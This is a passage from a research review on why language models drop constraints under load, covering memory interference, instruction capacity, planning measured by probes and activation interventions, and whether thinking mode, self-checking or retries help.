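Wang and Sun therefore ran a version with a fixed input of 46 keys, each updated the same number of times, and varied only how many of them the model had to track and report. Accuracy still fell as that number grew. Llama 4 Maverick's dropped from nearly 100% with two keys to less than 5% with 46. Input length can't explain this, because the stream of updates stayed equally long.

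Maverick does not seem to have a memory with a fixed number of slots. It got about two values right with 46 keys (5%), the same number as with two keys. But if its accuracy fell in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of keys, as Wang and Sun report for models generally, it would have been about 30% with 20 keys, or six correct values. That is more than two slots could hold, and a model with six slots would not fall back to two correct values with 46 keys.

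The order of the updates also changed the shape of the decline. When the updates came in strict sequence rather than shuffled, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a threshold and then dropped abruptly to almost zero. Wang and Sun call this a hard capacity limit. But slots wouldn't produce this sudden drop either, because a model with full slots should still get some answers right.

Across 30 open models, larger models resisted interference better, but those with longer context windows (the maximum amount of text a model can take in) did not. Size and window length together explained only 26% of the differences in score, and a later study reached a different conclusion about size.

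In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) tested 39 models on similar streams and found that model size explained 6% of the differences in recalling the latest value. They suggest that their sample obscured the relationship because it had more models that use only some of their parameters at a time. But size explained 49% of the differences in recalling the first value of each key.

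The contrast between recalling first values and recalling latest ones matters more for the idea of a single capacity. If one general memory limited both tasks, models that recalled first values well should also have recalled latest values well. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.21, and the data are compatible with anything from slightly negative to about 0.5. OpenAI's o1 shared the top score for first values but came 35th for latest ones.

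The scores have two problems. Most models recalled first values almost perfectly until there were 100 updates, so their scores vary too little to show a correlation clearly. GPT-5 and o1 also have the same overall score for first values, but GPT-5's should be about five points lower, because its accuracy fell to 38% at 300 updates while o1's stayed at 100%. The weak correlation therefore gives some reason to doubt that models have a single capacity, but it doesn't rule one out.

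Wang and Sun's attempts to reduce interference also suggest that the problem lies in retrieval. Telling models to forget the earlier updates barely helped, but inserting a fake exchange near the end of the prompt helped a great deal. In this exchange, the model appeared to have answered already and the user then began a new task. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well on 150 updates per key as it normally did on 30 to 45. The old values were still in the prompt, so the exchange can't have worked by freeing storage. It seems to have marked which values still counted.

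A new blood-pressure reading replaces the old one, but a new constraint usually adds to the earlier ones, as when a word limit follows a ban on commas. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports that attention can distinguish even very similar facts within the context window if each has a unique identifier. Interference should therefore be worst for constraints that resemble or supersede one another, such as two successive word limits, and milder for constraints of different kinds.

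### Replacement rules in meaningless text

Kutomanov's word-replacement task measures the load that instructions themselves impose. A typical rule is to replace "lake" with "stone" wherever it appears in a random stream of nouns. Both words in a rule are single tokens, and each position has only one correct word, so a program can score each replacement separately.

GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024, received 2,958 such tasks. They had between 1 and 256 rules and between 20 and 10,240 words of text, and gave 642,430 replacements to check. Kutomanov then estimated how each kind of load changed the log-odds of a correct replacement:

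η = ln(π / (1 − π))

where π is the probability that the replacement is right. A probability of 50% gives η = 0 and 95% gives η = 2.94. Effects on this scale add up, and a loss of 1 cuts the odds to 37% of what they were.

| Kind of load | Estimated change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Number of rules | −0.43 each time the list doubles |
| Place of the rule in the list | Almost none for the first eight rules; −1.05 for rules 65 to 128 |
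| Replacement density (share of distinct words that have a rule) | About −1 at one word in 16; about −9 when every word has a rule |
| Length of the text | Almost none up to about 270 words, then −1.6 per doubling |
| Position of the word in the answer | Little at the start, then −2.67 per doubling |

Text length determines how reliably the model replaces words at the start of its answer, and reliability then declines with word position. Far into the answer, replacements are about equally reliable in long and short texts, so the effects of length and position don't simply add together.

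The clearest evidence against a fixed number of slots is that GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell when a larger share of the words needed replacing, with the number of rules unchanged. With eight rules and a text made from 64 different words, it got almost every replacement right, so if it had slots, it must have had at least eight. With eight rules and a text made from only the eight words to be replaced, it got about half right, even though the text was shorter.

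The other effects don't look like slots either. The harm from a longer list grew from the start, at about the same rate per doubling, whereas slots should make extra rules harmless until the slots are full. Rules 65 to 128 were only moderately less reliable than the first, but they would almost never have worked if earlier rules had already filled the slots.

Kutomanov suggests that replacements in quick succession compete for a limited ability to apply rules. This ability would be a shared resource for using rules rather than storing them. The estimated loss grows with the chance that another word needing replacement lies within about one and a half words of the first.

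Some of the density effect may come from the model losing its place in the text, which is a real failure under load but not a failure to remember rules. In 995 of the 2,958 tasks, the model skipped or merged lines or stopped early, and every later replacement then counted as wrong. Those replacements make up about 28% of the total. Dense replacement made this much more likely, while the number of rules made no difference once length and density were held constant. Kutomanov suggests that a model copying a text keeps its place by matching the last few words it wrote against the original, which it can't do when every word has changed.

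### What a capacity of 37 rules means

Kutomanov uses these estimates to calculate an "instruction capacity" of 37 or 38 rules at 95% accuracy for GPT-4o mini. That figure applies to the easiest conditions and falls to 18 or 19 when every word needs replacing. If the capacity were a fixed number of slots, it shouldn't halve when more of the words need replacing.

Kutomanov calculates the capacity by starting from the log-odds under the easiest conditions, 18.81, and subtracting the 4.97 needed for 95% accuracy across tasks of varying difficulty. (This is more than 2.94, the log-odds of 95%, because the hard tasks pull the average down.) The capacity is the number of rules at which the penalty for lengthening the list, plus the separate penalties of all the rules in it, reaches the remaining 13.84. The figure is easy to misread as the length of list at which 5% of replacements go wrong, which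 is a different quantity.

At 37 rules, lengthening the list accounts for only about 2.2 of that total and the individual penalties for about 11. But each penalty lowers the reliability of only its own rule. By the same formulas, the 37th rule loses about 2.2 for the length of the list and 0.6 for its position. Its log-odds would still be about 16, far above the 95% line.

The capacity is therefore better used to compare models or conditions than to count the rules a model holds. For the same reason, it can't be compared directly with the number of keywords GPT-4o mini included on IFScale. The eight-rule comparison doesn't depend on this calculation, so it is more reliable evidence against slots. All of this evidence concerns one old model, and Kutomanov expects that other models may follow different laws. Newer models include thousands of required keywords, so they at least aren't limited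 to a small number of slots.

### A limit on the flow of information

A model that can still read everything in its prompt might be limited by how much information it can move from one part of the text to another. Schnabel and colleagues formalise this limit in *Lost in Transmission* (2025) with the bounded attention prefix oracle, an idealised model of a transformer.

It works by cutting the input in two at any point. The later part has to produce the answer, and it can learn about the earlier part in only two ways:

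- It receives a summary of at most *a* bits, which the earlier part composes without seeing what comes later.
- It can look up at most *b* tokens of the earlier part, choosing them in light of what it needs.

Each side can do unlimited computation, but communication between them is limited, and the method has to work wherever the input is cut. A problem is easy in this framework if some fixed *a* and *b* are enough for inputs of any length, and hard if the required communication keeps growing as inputs get longer.

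Looking up one item in a list of any length is easy because it takes a single token. Checking whether two strings are identical is also easy, since one mismatch shows that they differ. Deciding which of two symbols occurs more often is hard because no small set of tokens is enough to determine the majority. The summary therefore has to include a count, which needs more bits as the text gets longer. Working out whether a chain of links connects two points in a network is also hard.

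Schnabel and colleagues found that versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini did well on easy problems and failed on hard ones even when the inputs were fairly small. A limit on storage wouldn't explain that difference, because an easy problem can involve as many items as a hard one.

We can extend the same reasoning to constraints, although Schnabel and colleagues studied questions about a given text rather than writing under rules. A model can detect a broken ban on commas by finding a single comma, but it needs a count to check whether a draft has reached 400 words. Required keywords are harder to check than they seem, because a missing word leaves no token to look up. Halfway through an answer, the model has to track which of *k* keywords it has already used, which can take up to *k* bits. On this account, a long list would overload the model even if every keyword were perfectly readable.

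The framework predicts which kinds of problem will get harder as the input grows. It doesn't specify *a* and *b* for any real model, so it can't predict that a model will fail at nine constraints but not at eight.

### Can cognitive load theory measure a prompt?

Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s to improve teaching, allows a looser comparison between models and people. It separates the load of the task itself, which depends on how many elements a learner has to consider together, from the load added by poor presentation. Applied to prompts, the theory suggests that five interlocking constraints may be harder to follow than ten unrelated ones, and that scattered or confusing wording adds to the difficulty.

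Load is hard to measure independently of how often the model fails. Psychologists sometimes measure it in people by adding a second task and seeing how much worse they do on that task. Kutomanov proposes a similar test for models. A developer would place an ordinary prompt beside a word-replacement task, measure how much worse the replacements get, and express the prompt's load as the number of extra rules that would cause the same decline.

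This assumes that a prompt's load lowers accuracy the way extra rules do, which Kutomanov acknowledges is untested. Mittal's results give some reason to doubt it, since adding arithmetic to prompts with five constraints hurt compliance in o4-mini and Llama but not in DeepSeek. If every kind of work drew on the same resource, one would expect the arithmetic to hurt all three. A rule is also not a constant unit of measurement. With eight rules, GPT-4o mini lost almost none of its replacements in a sparse text but half of them in a dense one, so the number of rules a prompt is equivalent to could depend on which text the developer chose for the comparison.

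## Do models plan an answer before writing it, and is that planning limited?

A model can obey a ban on commas one token at a time, but other constraints depend on text it hasn't written yet. Suppose a prompt asks for a description of a lighthouse in exactly 50 words, where each sentence is longer than the one before and the first letters of the sentences spell LIGHT. The model has to divide the 50 words into five sentences of increasing length.

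The model might begin, "Long ago, a lighthouse stood above the old harbour." This sentence starts with L and breaks no rule. But it has nine words, so the other four sentences need at least 10, 11, 12 and 13. That brings the total to at least 55, so no continuation can follow every rule.

| Words in the first sentence | Ways to divide the remaining words |
|---|---|
| 4 | 108 |
| 5 | 54 |
| 6 | 23 |
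| 7 | 6 |
| 8 | 1 |
| 9 or more | 0 |

A model could avoid this trap without much of a plan. If it always opened with a four-word sentence, it would have 108 ways to continue, and it could count words as it wrote. It would still need to look ahead somewhat later on, because sentences of 4, 7, 12 and 14 words leave 13 words for the last one, which needs at least 15. So a correct answer doesn't prove that the model planned it, and researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether it did.

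Older models were much better at judging the length of a text than at writing to a set length. In *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Constrained Text Generation for Large Language Models*, Chen and Wan (2023) asked Llama 2 13B for sentences with an exact number of words. It got the number right 6% of the time and missed by seven words on average, while GPT-4 got it right about half the time. But when Llama counted the words in its own finished sentences, its counts were almost perfectly correlated with the true ones.

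### What a probe can read before the answer begins

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in a model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. They trained probes on these activations to predict features of the answer, including its length, the number of steps in a maths solution, the animal in a story, and the option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning. The probes beat chance on every feature, and within a family of models, they did better on the larger ones.

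Dong and colleagues call this planning, but a probe could predict answer length from the type or difficulty of the request, even if the model had not settled on a length. A request for an essay leads to a longer answer than a request for a capital city, and a hard maths problem takes more steps than an easy one. The models were also poor at estimating the length of their own answers when asked, although they could still have a plan that they can't report.

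Some dropped constraints are predictable in the same way. Ashok and May (*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, 2025) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether its answer would break a required format, such as exactly three bullet points. The probes made a prediction only when their confidence was high. For a harder format, structured data with set fields, the predictions were right at least 84% of the time on two of three sets of questions. On the third set, the probe's confidence was never high enough to make a prediction. Predictions were slightly worse for longer answers.

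Probes can also look better than they are. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, used them to predict which of five ingredients a recipe by Llama 3.1 8B would leave out. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time. But someone who ignored the activations and always guessed the more common outcome for each ingredient would have been right 77.4% of the time. A fairer measure is the share of the possible improvement that the probe achieves:

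*s* = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Here *s* is 28%. It would be 54% if the baseline were a single guess for all five ingredients, which is right 65% of the time. Agarwal adds that even the smaller gain may reflect only which ingredients suit which dish.

### Does the model use what the probe reads?

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, repeated the animal test and added an intervention. They gave a model the first sentence of a story and asked it to write the next sentence, introducing an animal. As Dong and colleagues had found, a probe could predict the animal fairly well in Llama 3 8B. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the activations at the prompt's last token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If these activations had determined the choice, the model should have switched to the other animal. Every model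 they tested switched in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal didn't change at all.

There may have been little to plan in any case. One continuation introduced "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives would suit many animals.

Hanna and Ameisen therefore propose a stricter definition. A model plans a word only if some representation inside it causes two things:

- **Forward planning:** the model later produces that word.
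- **Backward planning:** the model first writes text that prepares for the word.

Backward planning matters most for constraints like those in the LIGHT example. A plan for five sentences helps only if it makes the model keep the first one short.

The best-known example that meets both conditions comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. The model answered, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To study how it produced the rhyme, they approximated parts of the model with features, which are components that often respond to one recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features,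 the model ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead.

Lindsey and colleagues also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. In 70% of cases, the model ended its line with the injected word, restructuring the line to fit it. But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

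Few other models seem to store the rhyme at the line break and then use it. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested 14 models from three families. Probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, more clearly in larger models. The researchers then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this produced the new rhyme in up to 63% of completions, though that figure comes from only five pairs of prompts. In the other 13 models, including Llama 3.1 70B, it had almost no effect.

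Most of those models did switch rhymes when Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the word that the second line had to rhyme with. The models apparently look back at that word while writing instead of relying on a plan stored at the line break. A model could follow many constraints the same way, by looking back at the prompt when each one becomes relevant. If it drops one of these constraints, it may have failed to look back at it, in which case a larger capacity for planning wouldn't help.

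### Writing towards a word

Researchers disagree about how common backward planning is. It is easiest to see over very short distances. Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen3 models complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where "an" is correct because the next word is "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model used "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing the features for the planned word made the larger models less likely to write "an".

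In a similar test with subtraction, weaker models wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". They could subtract correctly but didn't use the result in time to choose the verb.

Hanna and Ameisen found that models plan a rhyme before writing it (forward planning) but do little to make the words before it lead up to it (backward planning). When they steered the larger models towards a different rhyme, the models produced it about 40% of the time. The words before the rhyme also changed, but they fit the new rhyme no better than the original words had.

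Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *What's the plan?*, where they studied 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and called implicit planning a "universal mechanism". In one test, they took the second line of a couplet the model had written, removed its last word, and gave it back to the model without the first line. If the model had been writing towards a rhyme in "-ick", for example, "And stood for years, enduring every" should tend to lead to "trick" even with no sign that the line belongs to a poem. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. When the researchers steered a model towards another rhyme, its new lines usually led to that rhyme about as well as the original lines had led to theirs.

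Both findings could be true because the studies tested different things. Maar and colleagues tested whether a line makes its rhyme more likely than chance, while Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a line written for a new rhyme suits that rhyme better than the old line would. A line that makes its rhyme only slightly more likely could pass the first test and fail the second.

Planning still doesn't seem to be universal. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot couplet to Gemma 2 2B, which added "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no representation of "habit" that affected the earlier words in the line, so the model seems to have improvised the rhyme.

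The same model did plan in some programming tasks, but improvised in others of the same kind. When writing a program to sort pairs by their second element, it wrote a comma because it was preparing for the "1" that selects that element. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed its test.

### How far ahead can a model plan?

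Most measurements of how far ahead models plan give short horizons. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), probes on a model's reasoning text had the correct token among their top five guesses more than half the time for the next two tokens. They could predict further ahead only in tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern. Ma and Rui found that in ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guesses based on word frequency, although probes could predict rhymes that were on average eight tokens away. *Internal Planning in Language Models* also concludes that the horizon depends on the task.

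The closest thing to a measured planning limit is measured in planning steps rather than distance. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) gave models a network in which several branches of equal length spread out from one point. The prompt gives the far end of one branch, and the model must name the first point on that branch. It has to trace the links between the two points within a single forward pass, so a longer branch requires more steps.

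A tiny model trained from scratch reached three steps, where "reached" means only that it did detectably better than chance. By the same measure, GPT-4o and Qwen3 32B reached five after training on the task, and GPT-5.4, with its reasoning turned off, reached seven after seeing a few examples. Training would probably have taken GPT-5.4 at least as far.

Two other results show that these figures, which range from three to seven steps, depend on training and are not a fixed planning budget. Models trained only on six-step problems never learned to solve them, whereas models trained on five-step problems could then solve some with up to eight. In an earlier study by Saparov and colleagues, small models trained on easy and hard problems together handled at least 15 steps almost perfectly. So a forward pass has room for at least 15 steps of this kind, and the ceiling of five to seven reflects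 what models discover without first being taught the shorter versions.

A model might handle separate requirements in parallel, so seven steps also don't equate to seven constraints. The number of branches may be a better analogy for the number of constraints, and the larger models easily handled ten branches, where the tiny one failed.

### The planning-budget hypothesis, stated so that it can fail

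Some researchers doubt that models can plan at all, because a forward pass has a fixed depth. Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that a system which takes constant time per token can't be doing principled reasoning on its own. Maar and colleagues quote this argument and reply that such a system could still do simpler, heuristic planning, which may be enough for a rhyme.

According to the planning-budget hypothesis, the computation before each token can coordinate only a limited number of interacting requirements. Requirements interact when the way a model meets one affects how it can meet another. Sentence lengths and a total word count interact, whereas a ban on the word "zebra" hardly affects a text about lighthouses. Adding an interacting requirement would do little harm up to the limit, but beyond it the model would plan worse for some or all of the requirements.

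One way to test this is to measure how well a probe can read a planned feature before the model writes the relevant text. Let *s*ⱼ(*k*) be the probe's score for feature *j*, measured as above, on prompts with *k* interacting constraints. The hypothesis predicts that:

1. *s*ⱼ(*k*) falls as *k* rises, but stays about the same if the added constraints don't interact with feature *j*.
2. The model breaks constraint *j* mostly in the answers where its plan for *j* was weak.
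3. Copying in a stronger plan, from a prompt with fewer constraints, makes the model more likely to meet constraint *j*.
4. Strengthening one plan in this way weakens the others.

The fourth prediction is the most distinctive, because if extra constraints only made each plan harder to form, improving one plan wouldn't necessarily damage another.

Nobody appears to have published these measurements. Dong and colleagues probed one feature at a time, and models in the rhyme studies had to produce only one rhyme. Chen and Wan (2023) came closest. They trained a probe to estimate, at each token, how many of up to five required keywords the model had already used. Across four models, its estimates correlated with the true number at 0.85 to 0.90.

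This suggests that models keep some record of their progress, which would help them plan the rest of a sentence. But the record covers keywords already written, not plans for later ones. Chen and Wan also didn't report whether this record got worse as the list grew. Part of the correlation may come from position, because a model has nearly always used more keywords by the end of a sentence than at the start.

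It would be better to probe for a feature that the prompt leaves open but a plan would have to include, such as the length of the first sentence in the LIGHT example. If a prompt demands 50 words, a probe could find the number 50 in the activations simply because the model has read the prompt. Each version of the prompt would also need to be the same length, because otherwise diluted attention could also weaken the plans.

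Existing benchmarks weren't built for this test. Vasileva chose constraints for the Constraint Saturation Evaluation partly for how well each could combine with others. Constraints that fix several features of the text at once scored poorly on this criterion because they conflict with many others. The criterion makes sense for a benchmark that needs solvable prompts, but it probably removes some of the constraints that take the most coordination.

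### Reasons to doubt a fixed budget

Even if probes became less accurate as constraints were added, the plans themselves might not have weakened. Extra constraints could change how the activations represent a plan, so that a probe trained on simple prompts no longer detects it. Researchers could train a new probe for each number of constraints, but the new probe might then pick up some other clue in the prompt. The interventions in the third and fourth predictions therefore matter more than the probe scores.

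A model also doesn't have to plan everything at the start. In the couplets that Hanna and Ameisen studied, larger Qwen3 models wrote most of the second line with little planning. Near its end, features that mark the end of a line of poetry became active, and the models attended to earlier text to find the rhyme. Dong and colleagues found that probes predicted the animal in a story well at the start of the answer, less well in the middle and better again near the end. According to *Internal Planning in Language Models*, models retain information about correct continuations they didn't choose, which might make it easier to switch to one of them later.

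A model that can plan only a little could therefore meet many constraints by dealing with each as it comes up. Limited planning would cause failures mainly where several constraints affect the same early choice, as in the first sentence of the LIGHT example.

It is also unclear whether different plans draw on the same limited capacity. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry information about rhymes in Gemma 2 9B contribute little when the model plans its answer to a question. Hanna and Ameisen similarly conclude that models learn to plan task by task and have no general planning mechanism. Separate mechanisms could still interfere with each other because they all write to the same activations, but that would need evidence.

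A model's capacity to plan also changes with training. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in models trained to follow instructions than in their base versions. Nainani and colleagues compared the two versions of Gemma 2 2B on programming tasks. The base version did as well as the instruction-tuned version on tasks where the tuned version had improvised, but worse on tasks where the tuned version had planned.

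Hanna and Ameisen suggest that early training might teach so little planning because the model learns to predict the next word of text people have already written, and never has to continue from a bad opening of its own. Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers penalises openings that ruin the rest of the answer. If such training improves planning, any planning budget is fixed only for a particular model on a particular kind of task, and a limit that training can raise may be better described as a lack of skill.

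## Does more thinking or a larger token allowance rescue dropped constraints?

A model that plans little before it writes can still plan in a reasoning trace. If the model drops constraints because it can't coordinate them in advance, a trace should mainly help with those that need coordination.

### The same model with thinking on and off

Comparisons between reasoning models and ordinary ones usually mix the effect of thinking with differences in training. Senthil Kumar avoids this in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* by using Qwen3 models, which can run with thinking on or off. Five of them, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, answered IFEval's prompts in both modes, with the same weights and the same request. To turn thinking off, the software adds an empty thinking block after the prompt, so the model goes straight to its answer. The grading program checked only the final answers,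 so a comma in the model's thinking couldn't count against a ban on commas.

Thinking lowered the joint pass rate at every model size, by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. It switched 10% to 20% of prompts between success and failure, but the gains and losses mostly cancelled out. In the 14-billion-parameter model, for example, thinking fixed 4.8% of answers and broke 5.4%.

Senthil Kumar sorted IFEval's 25 types of constraint into three groups. The table shows how many percentage points thinking added to the per-constraint pass rate:

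| Group | Examples | Qwen3, all answers | Qwen3, answers of similar length | Hunyuan, range over four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (5 types) | Word limits, frequency of a letter | +5.3 | +3.6 to +4.7 | +10.6 to +20.1 |
| Precision (9 types) | No commas, all lowercase, exact closing phrase | −8.5 | −1.6 to −2.3 | −5.3 to −9.6 |
| Neutral (11 types) | Required keywords, number of sentences | +0.6 | 0.0 to +1.9 | +1.6 to +4.1 |

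Senthil Kumar formed these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results. Constraint types that thinking consistently harmed became "precision". Of the rest, those that clearly required counting or coordination became "planning" if thinking had helped with them or done little harm. Constraints on the number of sentences, paragraphs or bullet points also require counting, but they went into the neutral group because thinking didn't reliably help with them. The gain of 5.3 points is therefore partly a result of selection. The Qwen3 data do show that thinking helps with some kinds of counting.

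Tencent's Hunyuan models provide a better test because they were not used to form the groups. In all four models, thinking improved results on the planning group and worsened them on the precision group, even though overall performance improved in three models and stayed the same in the fourth.

Thinking could help models meet planning constraints by making their answers longer, as well as by improving their planning. Several of these constraints set a minimum, such as at least 300 words or at least three highlighted passages, which a model can meet by writing more. Thinking did make Qwen3's answers longer on average, but most of the gain remained when Senthil Kumar compared answers of similar length. There was no such check for Hunyuan, where the gains were much larger.

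### Longer answers and other settings

A longer answer also gives a model more chances to use a forbidden comma or capital letter. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by at most 10%, 20% or 30%, the loss in the precision group shrank from 8.5 points to about 2. This suggests that length accounts for roughly three quarters of the loss.

The true share may be smaller, because some failures change the length of the answer. If a prompt asks for two responses and the model writes only one, the answer is shorter because the model broke the constraint, and matching by length would exclude that case. Matching excluded between 42% and 76% of all pairs, so Senthil Kumar treats the matched figures as a check, not as an estimate of length's effect. With thinking, the median answer length rose only in the smallest model and fell by 2 to 9 words in the others, so a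 few very long answers must have raised the averages.

Whether thinking helps or hurts overall seems to depend on how researchers run the model. Senthil Kumar's software always picked the most likely token. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) drew each token at random according to its probability, with some adjustments, and allowed up to 32,768 tokens. With those settings, thinking raised the joint pass rate on IFEval at all eight Qwen3 model sizes, by 0.2 to 4.7 points. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 85.0% with thinking and 83.0% without, compared with 73.8% and 75.1% in Senthil Kumar's test.

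Training made a bigger difference than turning thinking mode on or off. Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3 32B in thinking mode after several stages of training. It followed every instruction in 73% of IFEval prompts after a stage devoted to reasoning, and in 85% after two more stages, the last of which rewarded instruction following among other things.

One of their results fits poorly with the planning explanation, since a thinking trace should help a model plan length. In a creative-writing test that scored how close each text came to a target length, the finished model got 87.3 without thinking and 73.5 with it. IFEval mostly sets upper or lower word limits, while this test penalised any distance from the target, which may be why thinking helped on IFEval and hurt here.

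The effect also varies between models and kinds of instruction. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 forgot instructions slightly more often than their non-thinking counterparts, but some other models didn't show this. In *Inverse IFEval* (2025), which tests instructions that go against habits learned in training, Qwen3 models did better with thinking on. Li and colleagues, who had found that reasoning usually hurt compliance, also let each model decide whether to reason. This raised IFEval scores for 10 of 14 models, although the models often reasoned unnecessarily.

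### Mentioning a rule without keeping it

Senthil Kumar used a small model built for search to test whether models think about the constraints they go on to meet. It scored how relevant each stretch of a trace was to a constraint, and the highest score became the score for the whole trace. The correlation between this score and success was 0.02 in the planning group, −0.05 in the precision group and 0.15 in the neutral group.

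Senthil Kumar suggests that there is an "execution gap", in which a model's trace contains the right content but the model doesn't carry it out in the answer. In one example, Qwen3 1.7B had to write two poems with at least 300 words in total. In its trace, it set a target of at least 150 words for each, and it ended its answer with the note "Word count: 300", but the answer had only 247 words. In another, Qwen3 4B had to write an employee evaluation form in which the letter "i" appeared fewer than six times. It counted letters at length in its trace and settled on five, but the answer contained 69.

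But both traces were poor plans. In the first, the model never drafted a line or counted a word. In the second, it left out most of the text it was about to write, and it wrongly found an "i" in "teamwork" but none in "reliability". Both traces would count as highly relevant because they discuss the rule. The near-zero correlation therefore shows that mentioning a rule isn't enough, but it is weak evidence about whether careful checking would help.

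In *Light-IF*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2025) blame dropped constraints on "lazy reasoning", in which a model restates rules without checking them. One of their prompts asked for an article whose fourth sentence had "light" or "lights" as its third word. Qwen3 32B's reasoning included a reminder to check the requirements but never worked out the sentence. A model they had trained to draft and check its answers began the sentence with "under the neon lights", counted the words, found "neon" in third place, and rewrote the sentence as "Under neon lights are whispered stories."

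Their 32-billion-parameter model outscored the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on instruction-following tests. This fits the idea that checking helps, but the training also rewarded the model directly for each constraint it met, so it may have improved for reasons unrelated to its reasoning traces.

Careful checking can still fail if the model miscounts. Vasileva describes a prompt for seven sentences whose word counts had to form a palindrome, so that the first matched the seventh, the second matched the sixth, and so on. Claude 4.7 Opus drafted, counted and corrected its sentences, but the final counts were 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9, which left two of the three pairs off by one word. Llama 3.1 405B, with no visible reasoning, wrote four sentences and then repeated the first three in reverse order, which guaranteed a palindrome. The palindrome was the only constraint in the prompt, so competition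 from other constraints can't explain Claude's failure.

### Can copied activations repair the failures?

Senthil Kumar also used activation patching to test whether these failures begin while the model reads the prompt. The test covered 215 cases from four model sizes in which one mode met a constraint and the other broke it. For each case, Senthil Kumar saved the activations from running the prompt in the successful mode, copied the output of one component in one layer into the failing mode at the prompt tokens only, and let the model write a new answer. If the new answer met the constraint, the copied activations might have contained what the failing run lacked.

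At least one such patch worked in 52% of the 156 precision cases and 31% of the 59 planning cases. The gap in average repair rates was widest in the 14-billion-parameter model, at about 30 percentage points. Senthil Kumar takes this to suggest that a model often has what it needs for exact form once it has read the prompt, whereas planning benefits partly from writing the trace.

The two tests differ in the effect thinking had, as well as in the type of constraint. The precision test uses constraints that thinking broke, so the patched model still writes a trace before its new answer. The planning test uses constraints that thinking fixed, so the patched model has to meet them without a trace. A symmetric comparison would also need precision constraints that thinking fixed and planning constraints that it broke. Such cases exist, since thinking broke 39 planning constraints across the five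 model sizes.

The method has a more basic problem. According to the paper's appendix, the two versions of each prompt are identical up to the empty thinking block at the end. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so the block can't affect any activations before it. The patch covers only the part that the two versions share, so the copied activations should be the same as the ones they replaced, apart from rounding errors.

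This would explain why it hardly mattered which part of the model Senthil Kumar patched. Average repair rates for attention and for the other main component of each layer differed by at most 1.2 points. In cases that at least one patch repaired, about 78% of all patches worked. Those cases might also have recovered without a patch, because a tiny rounding difference can change one word and, with it, the rest of the text. Runs that write a long trace have more chances to diverge, which might be why more precision cases recovered. Rerunning every failure without a patch would test this. Unless far fewer cases recover that way, the 52% and 31% figures can't show where the failures begin.

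### Plans, corrections and retries

IFEval prompts have at most three constraints, so they can't show whether thinking helps models follow many constraints at once. Vasileva tested three remedies on the Constraint Saturation Evaluation, each with three models. The main measure was a threshold, the smallest number of constraints at which the joint pass rate falls below 50%.

The first remedy told Claude 4.7 Opus, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to write a plan before answering. A control prompt gave them the same token allowance but no such instruction. The per-constraint pass rates for *k* constraints were almost the same:

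- Control: 93.0% × 0.948ᵏ⁻¹
- Plan first: 90.2% × 0.952ᵏ⁻¹

With eight constraints, both formulas give about 64%. The threshold didn't move consistently in either direction, and GPT-5.5's fell from eight constraints to seven. Two of the models wrote a plan every time and the third wrote one in 56% of its answers, so the models mostly followed the instruction.

In the second remedy, the model had to check and revise its own answer. The joint pass rate didn't change for Claude 4.7 Opus, and it rose by 3.7 points for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for DeepSeek. Vasileva expected the least reliable model to gain most, because it had more near misses to repair. But DeepSeek often ran out of tokens, so some of its gain may have come from having another chance to finish an answer. The comparison is also inexact because some second attempts produced no response.

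The third remedy gave GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Llama 4 Maverick five attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any answer met every constraint. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵

If a model succeeds a third of the time, at least one of five independent answers should succeed 87% of the time, a gain of 53 points. Vasileva predicted gains of 51 to 54 points for the three models, but the largest observed gains were 22 to 24 points, about two fifths of what was predicted. The five answers almost always differed in wording but tended to fail on the same prompts.

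Differences in difficulty between prompts could account for the whole shortfall, even if no attempt influences the next. The prediction appears to use an average success rate, which overstates the gain from repeated attempts if some prompts are harder than others. Suppose a model succeeds 3% of the time on half of the prompts and 63% of the time on the other half. Its average is 33%, but five independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to only 57%, a gain of 24 points.

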